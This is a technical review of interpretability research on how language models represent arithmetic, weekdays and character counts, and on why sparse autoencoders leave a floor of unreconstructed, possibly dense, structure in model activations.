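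Finding Fourier structure in a model isn't enough to show that the model calculates with it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that this structure appears in every language model studied, but that a linear readout can use it to separate the classes only under some training conditions.

### The same neurons at two levels

A heuristic neuron and a wave can be the same thing. Suppose a neuron's activation depends on the sum $s$ as follows:

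$$z = \max\left(0,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi (s - c)}{T} - 0.9\right)$$

With $T = 10$ and $c = 5$, it fires only on sums that end in 5, because the cosine is just 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a digit-pattern heuristic. With $T = 100$ and $c = 92$, it is a range heuristic that fires on sums from 85 to 99 (and would also fire from 185 to 199).

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons much like these in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 18, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of that layer's MLP, fire periodically as the sum increases. They form clusters with periods from 2 to 100. Each neuron writes along one fixed line, but the outputs within a cluster add up to a vector that points to the sum's angle on the circle for that period. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer's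 MLP instead left it at 86%. The model uses the same 28 neurons for questions such as "what month is six months after August?", where it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

These neurons may also supply the missing multiplication. Llama's MLPs compute each neuron's activation by multiplying two separate readings of the residual stream. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, the first reading responded to one number and the second to the other in about 17 of the 28 neurons, so their activations contain the products that the identity needs. In plain addition, however, both readings responded to both numbers in every neuron, so the exact calculation is still unknown.

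The two accounts therefore seem to describe mostly the same mechanism at different levels. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what single neurons do with that representation. One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's ablations supports this. Removing only the helix from a number's vector hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector, so any other heuristics probably get their information about the number from the helix too.

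Researchers still disagree about how much of the arithmetic the waves explain. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of a more complex mechanism, and Anthropic found latents for numbers that start with particular digits, a pattern that a few waves can't describe. The missing quarter of GPT-J's performance could be due to such extra rules or to an imprecise fit.

### Longer sums and carrying

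Nearly all of this evidence comes from short sums with one-token answers. A model that writes a long answer from left to right must compute whether the lower digits will carry before it writes them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write out their working, argues that the importance of carrying casts doubt on whether the addition circuits found so far are unique or faithful to what models do. The two paths in Haiku weaken this objection for short sums, because they get the right answer without a separate carry. The objection is more serious for long sums, because a rough estimate of a ten-digit sum doesn't determine its middle digits.

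Models can learn to represent a carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found such a representation in a small model trained only on multiplication, with spaces between the digits of its answers. The paper suggests that large models don't develop one because their training data never required systematic carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes an intermediate mechanism, in which a language model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it, with some noise, to get the next digit. If so, errors should be most common when the sum of the lower digits is very close to the threshold for a carry.

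### When an explanation is long

Nikankin and colleagues identified 3,200 neurons for addition, which cover all 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, or about 28 sums per neuron. The bag of heuristics is therefore a much shorter explanation than a table of answers, but a much longer one than the schoolbook method. It may get shorter if someone finds patterns among the rest of the neurons like those Feucht and colleagues found in 28 of them, which they described with one formula and a handful of periods.

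A long explanation is still an explanation if people can check its parts and know how they combine. Here, most of the neurons have a recognisable role, and their effects on the logits largely add up. A researcher can list the heuristics that apply to a given sum and correctly predict that removing them will make the model fail. If the computation were non-decomposable, its individual parts would not have identifiable roles.

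But nobody has yet shown that the heuristic labels are accurate enough to replace the neurons. Ablation shows that the neurons matter, but a label such as "the result is between 150 and 180" describes only when a neuron fires, not how strongly. Small inaccuracies could add up across hundreds of neurons. If replacing each of 200 neurons with its label changes a logit by 0.1 in a random direction, the total error is typically about $0.1 \times \sqrt{200}$, or 1.4. In the example with invented numbers, the logit for 95 is only 2 higher than the logit for 85. Such errors may be why counting the heuristics that apply to a problem doesn't predict whether the model will solve it.

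The best test would be to replace each neuron's activation with the value its label predicts and see whether the model can still add. Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment with fitted waves comes closest.

A heuristic such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" rarely applies in ordinary text, so a sparse latent can represent it well. But a single sum may need many such latents at once. A dictionary that allows too few active latents per token would leave the weaker heuristics in its reconstruction error, even though each is simple.

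## Always-present variables and computation that cannot be taken apart

A language model can use hundreds of heuristic neurons at once to compute a sum like 36 + 59. Most of these neurons have a recognisable role, so the computation can be explained, although the explanation is long. To say what would make an explanation impossible, we need to distinguish the number of inputs a part is active on from the number of parts needed to explain a single input.

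A dense variable is high on the first count because the model represents it on nearly every token, but it may be a single named quantity with a clear use, like position in the sentence or confidence in the next token. Non-decomposable computation is high on the second count for every input and in every basis (whatever directions or other units one uses to describe the activations).

A useful explanation has to be short, and it has to predict what the model would do if something in the input or the activations changed. "The model answered Paris" is short but explains nothing. Two imaginary networks that each read 1,000 bits differ in whether they have a description that meets both requirements. The first reports whether the number of ones is even. Every bit matters on every input, because flipping any bit flips the answer, but a single sentence describes the computation completely. The second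 has a random weight for each pair of bits and adds up the weights of all pairs in which both bits are one. If half the bits are ones, it adds up about 125,000 weights. None of them means anything alone, and no change of basis reduces the information they contain.

Most structure in language models probably lies between these extremes. The table lists four intermediate cases.

| Structure | Possible example | Test |
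|---|---|---|
| Subspace with no preferred axes | Binding vectors | Train several dictionaries and see whether the subspace recurs while its individual directions change |
| Curved manifold | Number of characters so far in a line | Vary the quantity and see whether the activations trace a curve |
| Many rare features that look like noise | Facts about small businesses | Train a dictionary on text where those features are common |
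| Many small parts that all matter | Arithmetic heuristics | Compare removing parts one at a time with removing them together |

### Subspaces without axes

Dense latents from different training runs spanned much the same subspace, although the individual latents differed. This suggests that the subspace is the right unit to study, but it isn't conclusive, because dictionaries also learn unstable latents around attention sinks, where the model may have only one direction to represent.

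Removing single directions from a plane is a causal test of whether it holds two separate quantities. If it does, removing the right direction destroys one quantity and leaves the other intact. No direction does this if the plane holds seven weekdays arranged in a circle. For example, removing the direction at right angles to Monday leaves Monday distinct but merges Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday and Thursday with Friday. Removing any other direction also mixes up days, so changing the day cleanly requires intervening on the whole plane.

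Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, turned this idea into a definition. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
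- The parts are never active together, as with different breeds of dog.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it in either way. The practical test for the second condition is to find the direction along which the most points lie close to a single value. If two features are never active together, at least half of the points lie at zero along one of the axes. For seven points spaced evenly around a circle, a thin band can cover only two, or 29%.

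The definition doesn't cover every sense of "no preferred axes". In a perfectly round Gaussian cloud, any two perpendicular axes are independent, so the cloud counts as reducible even though no pair of axes is better than another. The definition is also purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't describe how the model uses the feature.

### Circles for days and months

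SAEs can help find irreducible features because they tend to represent each one with many latents that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of existing GPT-2 SAEs by direction, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined their shape. Three groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. Few of the other high-scoring groups had an obvious meaning, and the researchers couldn't say whether interpretable ones are rare or their method missed them.

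They then tested whether larger models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day or month, they moved the point on the circle to a different day or month and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the entire vector from a prompt about the other day or month, so two dimensions out of thousands were nearly enough to specify the day or month.

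This doesn't show that the model adds by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months with ordinary addition, then converts the sum to a month. The two results are compatible if the circle identifies the starting month and the model does the addition in another form. A model can also have a circle without being able to do the task. GPT-2 has one for weekdays but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, when random guessing would get about 7.

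The circle may or may not be continuous. Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested in 2024 that it would be natural to speak of one multi-dimensional feature if it were, for instance if midnight on Tuesday lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, make a good case that the space between the vectors for the days of the week is empty. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a smooth ring through the average vectors for the seven days. When they moved the weekday's vector around the ring at layer 2 in equal steps, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Earlier work had reported a smooth response, but in those experiments the steering was done close to the output, where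 few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a step.

They also looked for anything that might fill the gaps:

- **Time of day:** Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the ring, which separated late times from early ones, changed it by one to two hours.
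- **Uncertainty:** For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the ring.
- **Ordinary text:** The surrounding words moved all seven days together without rotating them. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, seven clusters remained.

The steps in the output are weaker evidence than the other results, because the scores of the weekday tokens account for part of the pattern. Weekdays are also inherently discrete, so the results might differ for colours or temperatures.

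If the result holds, seven latents could represent the day with only one active at a time, even though the circle counts as irreducible. This dictionary would leave out the order of the days. That loss matters if later layers use the order, but we can't tell whether they do from statistics about the activations.

### A curve that counts characters

A better candidate for a continuous feature is the number of characters in the current line, which a model needs to track when it breaks lines at a fixed width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this count by adding up the lengths of tokens, which vary, and represents it along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Families of sparse latents divide the curve into stretches, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one location. Attention heads then "twist"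 the curve to help work out where the line should end.

Bending a number line into a curve makes nearby values easier to tell apart. Neighbouring points on a simple curve still have almost parallel vectors, and Olah suspects that models may fold such curves into extra dimensions to separate them. If so, a researcher who keeps only the two or three directions of greatest variance could discard part of the representation as noise.

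The character count is a dense variable, but whether its latents are dense depends on the dictionary. Suppose lines are 80 characters wide and every position is equally common. Eight latents that each cover 20 positions would each fire on 25% of tokens, while 80 latents that each cover two positions would each fire on 2.5%. In both cases, two latents are active at any position. A dictionary with no dense latents can therefore still represent a dense variable by splitting it across many sparse latents.

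In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes two ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. It can give each point its own latent, or use a few latents as coordinates for the whole manifold. In real models, Goodfire found something in between, with latents that cover overlapping regions of different sizes. On a temperature manifold in Llama 3.1 8B, one latent was labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another, at the opposite end, had a label about extreme heat. Grouping latents that fire together recovered the overall shape.

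*Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, a replication of the character-counting work, found SAE latents that respond most strongly at a particular position and less on either side. Automatically generated labels often did not describe these latents' role in counting, so someone who reads only the labels can overlook the variable.

Curved features don't by themselves undermine sparse methods. Olah separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they are linear, meaning that they combine by addition and a longer vector represents a stronger feature. A curved feature can be linear in this sense without being one-dimensional, because each point on the curve defines a direction that the model can scale up or down. Most existing methods would then need few changes, but they would need a fundamental rethink if features weren't linear.

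### Many parts at once

A different problem is that a dictionary may miss many rare features. Olah notes that a dictionary with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have a hundred times as many features as the dictionary.

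Rare features could make a sparse computation look like noise. Suppose a model has 100 million features and each appears on one token in 10 million. An average token then has only ten features, so its full description would be short. But each feature appears only about 100 times in a billion tokens, and a dictionary of 13 million latents is too small to represent most of them. Training a dictionary only on text about San Francisco would make some of these features common enough to learn. If the residue on that text shrank and the new latents made sense, part of the apparent noise must have come from rare features.

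This estimate assumes that a model needs a separate feature for each fact it stores. A fact may instead depend on many small contributions, none of which represents the fact on its own. Removing any one of them would then do little damage, but removing them all would do a lot. A thousand neurons that each hold a noisy copy of the same number can be described as a single variable, whereas a thousand neurons with unrelated roles need a thousand descriptions. If those roles make sense only in combination, the computation is non-decomposable.

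### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that much of a model's knowledge may not take the form of features. Good evidence supports the weak hypothesis that models represent many things as directions. The strong hypothesis is that all of a model's computation consists of operations on such directions, each with one meaning a person can understand. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

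Smith objects that an explicit representation can only postpone an explanation. If a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature, we still need to explain how it computes that feature, which might depend on the alphabet alone or also on grammar. If every piece of knowledge required another explicit representation, the chain would never end. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith concludes that some knowledge must be tacit, meaning that the system behaves as if it knew a rule without explicitly representing it. For example, a chess program might move knights correctly through a collection of circuits, none of which represents the rule for how knights move.

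Search gives a clearer example. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose one move over another because its search through future positions gave that move a higher expected value. We can see which move it chose, but the reason may exist only in the search as a whole.

One reader replied that researchers can't currently tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or true but with features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the model of separate directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, and gave the circles of Engels and colleagues as an example. Another reader asked whether the nonlinear MLP layers were already a counterexample. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but said people had hoped that whatever didn't fit the feature model would behave like noise. In a later review of the essay,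 Smith wrote that the title would have been better with "is wrong".

The argument is convincing against treating a catalogue of features as a complete explanation, but much weaker as support for the claim that some computation has no short description. A tree search can involve a huge number of positions, but a paragraph can describe the procedure, and the value of each position can be checked separately. Arithmetic heuristics are also tacit, since no neuron contains the rules of addition, but researchers could still describe what most of the neurons do.

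Smith also cites a more direct argument from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Sutton argued that researchers should stop building simple theories of the mind into AI systems. Even if hand-written rules make poor AI, rules might still describe a trained system. Smith also acknowledges that Sutton may be wrong.

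### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that methods that study one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find structure that the model doesn't use. The activations contain patterns from the training data, and a model with limited capacity can't use all of them.

In one of their examples, ten neurons approximate the square of a number:

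$$x^2 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\, \text{ReLU}(a_i x + b_i)$$

The next layer uses only the weighted sum, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters. An SAE's training doesn't take this into account, so it will learn latents for the other nine dimensions as well. In a large network where thousands of such calculations share neurons, many of these latents might look almost meaningful, and the next layer would seem to combine them in a very complicated way. Although the network is only squaring a number, a researcher could easily mistake this for computation that can't be broken into parts.

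In another example, the objects are blue and red squares and circles. A dictionary with one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", needs one active latent per object, while a dictionary with separate latents for colour and shape needs two. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the combinations, even if later layers use colour and shape separately. The penalty instead favours separate latents when three features are active in each of two groups, because nine combinations are then active but only six separate features. In either case, the model might use the less sparse option.

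A reader objected that knowing a model represents red squares would still be very useful, even if the model stores "red" and "square" separately. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that one could defend raw neurons in the same way, since they contain all the information and have no reconstruction error. In their view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's own units from how later layers use the activations. Another reader showed that in the squaring example, the right direction can be found from the gradients, which measure how the output responds to each activation. This supports their main recommendation to use more information about how the network computes. They consider transcoders a step toward this, though standard versions have similar problems.

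They also agreed that their argument wasn't conclusive. The underlying calculation in each of their examples is simple, so none involves irreducible computation. But the examples do show how a simple calculation can appear dense when the method divides it badly.

### Training a model with few connections

Another way to find out how much density a model needs is to force it to be sparse during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. In most places inside each layer, they also allowed no more than a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

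They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could solve it with all other components fixed at their average values. At the same overall prediction error, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense ones. Removing only the components in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

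The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors in the full sparse model, and also in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore use a similar method, even though their weights are much harder to read.

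Among models with the same total number of parameters, sparser ones had smaller circuits but predicted text worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, partly because current chips are built for dense multiplication. The researchers also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

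These models still had some dense structure. They included a full table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning and the model uses only one row at a time. Without the table, the sparse weights would have had to memorise common pairs of tokens. Concepts also remained spread over several components, especially in harder tasks, perhaps because the models were too narrow or because some sharing is useful at any width. Testing wider models could help to distinguish these explanations.

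So a model of this size and ability doesn't need dense weights, at least for Python. The experiment is weaker evidence about large models, because the tasks were simple and the researchers closely studied only three circuits, which they picked for their apparent simplicity. Fixing unused components at their averages is also an easier test than replacing them with values from other texts. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

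In preliminary work on existing dense models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

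A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models. However, a dense model's weights might be just as readable in a different basis that researchers haven't found yet.

### What a failed decomposition proves

When a method fails to decompose a network, the failure rules out at most the descriptions that method could have found. An SAE represents activations as a sum of fixed directions and computes each latent with one linear map followed by a simple threshold. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that features can combine linearly in the activations even if no linear map can recover them accurately. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear map that works for every combination of active features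 needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. A method that solves for a sparse combination separately on each input can work with a number of dimensions that grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. Such a method may therefore recover features that a linear map can't.

The problem goes beyond SAEs, because saying that a computation can't be taken apart is a claim about every possible description of it. The digits of π pass ordinary tests of randomness, yet a short program generates them all. Mathematicians have also proved that no procedure can find the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary object. Repeated failed attempts to take a computation apart can make it less likely that another method would work, but they can't rule it out.

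Narrower claims can be proved, such as that no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. But this rules out only one kind of explanation for addition, because an intermediate layer of latents makes it possible to detect the sum.

Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own parts.

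Failures to find sparse explanations would be more informative if researchers first measured what their methods can find. They could build a known sparse computation into a network about the size of the real model, hide it among other activity and run the same method on both. If the method can't recover the planted computation, we learn almost nothing from its failure on the real model. If it reliably recovers the planted computation but still fails on the real model, the model probably doesn't contain a computation of that kind, though it may have a short description of another kind.

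## Whether dense structure sets a floor on reconstruction error

If a model contains activity that sparse methods can't break down, some of it should end up in their reconstruction error. Enlarging the dictionary would then reduce the error less and less, until it reached a reconstruction floor, a level that adding more latents can't lower. Researchers have looked for a floor by training dictionaries of many sizes and by studying the error that remains.

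Strictly speaking, the floor is zero, because an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector exactly. In practice, there is a meaningful floor if the error barely falls as the dictionary widens across all trainable widths.

### Scaling fits that contain a constant

When Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4, they found that a single formula described the error well. With $n$ latents in the dictionary and $k$ active on each token, the FVU was roughly

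$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary size $n$ grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$, so it is the fitted floor. The floor is 0.20 with $k = 32$ active latents and 0.18 with $k = 128$. For a dictionary of 16 million latents with 128 active, the formula gives a total error of 0.23, about three quarters of which is the floor. The floor falls slowly as $k$ increases, but the formula applies only while $k$ is far below the number of dimensions.

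Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and they added the constant because it substantially improved the fit. They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones may resemble random noise. As a control, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with 32 active latents. The error fell with dictionary size $n$ as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for activations of a similar size from GPT-2 Small. At these rates, halving the error takes a dictionary 14 times as large for the activations and 33 million times as large for the noise. The error from a noise-like component would therefore look constant in any feasible experiment.

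Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the same kind of curve to Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance that SAEs leave unexplained. Engels and colleagues obtained

$$\text{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This gives an error of 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.22 at about a million. Going from a million latents to infinitely many would lower it only to 0.19. The GPT-4 formula also gives a floor of 0.19 for 60 active latents. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two fits are for different models, SAE types and network depths.

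### Why a few latents can't rebuild a dense signal

Suppose a signal has 100 independent coordinates, each with a new value from the same Gaussian distribution on every token. Let the dictionary have an antipodal pair of latents for each coordinate, with the pairs at right angles to one another, so that each coordinate uses one active latent whatever its sign. With $k$ active latents, the best this dictionary can do is to rebuild the $k$ largest coordinates. If a share $q$ of the coordinates exceeds a cutoff $t$ in size, those coordinates hold the following share of the signal's energy, or average squared length:

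$$2\left[\,t\,\phi(t) + 1 - \Phi(t)\,\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability.

| Active latents, out of 100 coordinates | Share of energy rebuilt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44% |
| 25 | 72% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 73 | 99% |

Ten active latents leave 56% of the dense signal's energy unreconstructed, even though the dictionary contains exactly the right directions. Ten latents would reconstruct the signal perfectly if only ten of its coordinates were nonzero on each token.

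Adding other directions reduces the missed share, but very slowly. With one active latent and $n$ directions spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional space, the missed share falls roughly as $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. In 100 dimensions, even reducing it to a half would take more than $10^{15}$ latents.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, proved a bound for a related case. They consider a vector $h = a v + b g$, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $g$ is Gaussian noise spread equally over $m$ other dimensions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary has one latent for each of these $m + 1$ directions, all at right angles, and activations may be negative. The code $z$ minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$. The part of the code that describes the noise, $z_g$, then satisfies

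$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_g\|^2 \le b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

The penalty zeroes every coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$, and $u$ is this threshold measured in standard deviations of one coordinate. With 25-dimensional noise and $u = 1$, the code can recover at most 48% of the noise's energy. At the same penalty, the limit falls to 5.4% in 100 dimensions and 0.3% in 225, because spreading the same energy over more dimensions makes each coordinate smaller.

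They also prove an analogous theorem for TopK. The calculation with Gaussian coordinates shows why it should hold. Ten active latents reconstruct 44% of the energy in 100 dimensions but only about 8% in 1,000.

The L1 theorem is about encoding with an ideal dictionary, not what training would produce. It also assumes that activations vary equally in every direction, which real activations do not. Ma and colleagues treat the result as motivation for their experiments. They wanted to know why latents that seem to detect reasoning might only detect its typical wording. A word such as "wait" gives a stable signal along one direction, while reasoning varies in many ways, so a sparse code may keep the word and lose the rest. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated tokens into text without any reasoning activated 45% to 90% of their candidate "reasoning" latents.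 This fits the theorem, but such latents could also arise for other reasons.

Most of the dense structure that researchers have found in language models is far from this worst case. The confidence signal in Gemma 2 2B lies largely along one line, and the nearly 50 dense latents at that model's last layer would span only about 25 dimensions if they all came in exact antipodal pairs. A dictionary can rebuild such signals well because it has latents for them. However, 25 pairs could take up to 25 of the roughly 60 latents active on a token, leaving fewer for everything else. Known dense variables can therefore raise the error indirectly at a fixed L0. Dense structure could set a floor directly only if it were spread over many more dimensions, or were too weak in each direction for the dictionary to learn a latent for it.

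### Curvature as a rival explanation

A floor could also come from curved features. A handful of active latents can reach only a flat region, so some error should remain when activations lie on a curved surface. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling curves to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It compared the results with the shape of the activations, measured by how many dimensions they fill locally and how quickly they bend away from a flat surface.

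Most layers have dictionaries of only two sizes, which is too few to estimate a floor. A floor could be estimated at six layers, three in each model, and in both models it was higher where the activations were more curved and filled more dimensions. With three layers per model, that order would appear in both by chance 1 time in 36, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Zaher and colleagues generated 150 artificial surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions and trained SAEs on each to separate the effects of curvature from those of dimension. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined the error that remained with the largest dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly.

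However, the flat surfaces don't show that dense structure is harmless. They had at most 16 dimensions, and the SAEs had 32 active latents per input, enough to cover every dimension at once. A flat Gaussian cloud with 100 dimensions would have left some reconstruction error.

Curved structure with few dimensions also doesn't set a lasting floor on reconstruction error. Suppose a feature moves around a circle and the dictionary covers the circle with evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. If the nearest latent is at an angle $\delta$ from the true point, the reconstruction misses a fraction $\sin^2\delta$ of the point's squared length. Eight latents miss 5% on average, and 80 latents miss 0.05%. On a curved surface with many dimensions, the number of latents needed grows much faster as the target error shrinks, so widening the dictionary can reduce the error extremely slowly. Zaher and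 colleagues accordingly describe a residual that extra width reduces "only slowly over the widths we can train", and leave open what would happen with unlimited width.

### Splitting the residue into two parts

Scaling curves show only how large the residue is. Engels and colleagues examined the vectors themselves, using Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct and, as Delisle and Tan showed, can make the overall error look too small. This left about 247,000 activation vectors. On 150,000 of them, they fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the SAE's error $e$ from the original activation $x$, and they tested it on the rest:

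$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

If a dictionary captured nothing along some direction, the error along it would be a fixed linear function of the activation, and $B$ would predict it perfectly. In practice, $B$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error across SAEs, and it explained less for dictionaries with more latents or a higher L0. A linear predictor of the error's squared length explained between 70% and 95% of its variance.

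Part of the linear error arises because SAE reconstructions are too short. In Gemma Scope, they are about 10% shorter than the original vectors. If $B$ only corrected this, its predictions would have a cosine similarity near 1 with $x$. The actual similarity was about 0.5, so $B$ must also have captured something else.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed at about 12.2% of the activation variance at every dictionary size, while the linear error shrank. The fitted curves divide the total FVU as follows.

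| Latents | Error that more latents would remove | Linear error that remains | Nonlinear error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| About 1 million | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Infinitely many (extrapolated) | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to features that the smaller dictionaries lack. About two thirds of the extrapolated floor is nonlinear error. Larger SAEs also mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. But the nonlinear error stayed flat as the dictionary grew only at this layer and at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, both near the middle of their models. At four other layers, two in each model, it fell somewhat, though few SAEs were available there.

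#### What nonlinear error may consist of

An SAE can create nonlinear error even when the model contains no nonlinear features. In the example with 100 Gaussian coordinates, the signal is a sum of fixed directions with varying strengths. The dictionary reproduces a coordinate when it is large and drops it when it is small. If it misses a share $q$ of the energy, the best linear prediction of the error in a coordinate $s$ is $q s$, which explains a share $q$ of that error. With ten active latents, $q$ is 0.56, so 44% of the error counts as nonlinear. With 50 active latents, $q$ falls to 0.07 and the nonlinear share rises to 93%.

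This example also reproduces the finding that the linear share falls as SAEs improve. But it predicts a linear share of only 31% for the 16,384-latent dictionary, while the fitted curves give about 61%. Real dictionaries must therefore also miss some directions more systematically than this example does.

Engels and colleagues reach a similar view by modeling an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense part. The error then has three sources: features the dictionary lacks, the dense part, and the SAE's mistakes in representing the features it has. They propose that the linear error mostly contains the missing features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error mostly contains the SAE's mistakes. On this account, the largest part of the extrapolated floor comes mostly from the SAE's mistakes rather than from dense structure in the model.

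Tests of the method used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations whose true features were known. The tests removed some latents and added known amounts of noise, either to the artificial activations to imitate a dense part, or to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes. The method's estimates of the two parts correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. However, the method failed on data made from random directions, where the estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features even without noise. Its accuracy therefore depends on real features being arranged like the SAE's latents.

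#### Tests of the two parts

Engels and colleagues then checked whether the two kinds of error really differ:

- **Predicting the length:** If a vector is a sum of a few features at right angles, each either off or on at a fixed strength, its squared length is a linear function of the vector. With strengths 2 and 3, for instance, a predictor can add 4 when the first feature is on and 9 when the second is. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the nonlinear error was less predictable from the activation than that of the linear error, which suggests that it contains fewer sparse features.
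- **Training new SAEs:** They trained one SAE on each part of the error from the 16,384-latent dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part missed 59% of its variance, and the one for the linear part missed 54%. A language model's explanations of the latents were also about five percentage points less accurate for the nonlinear part.
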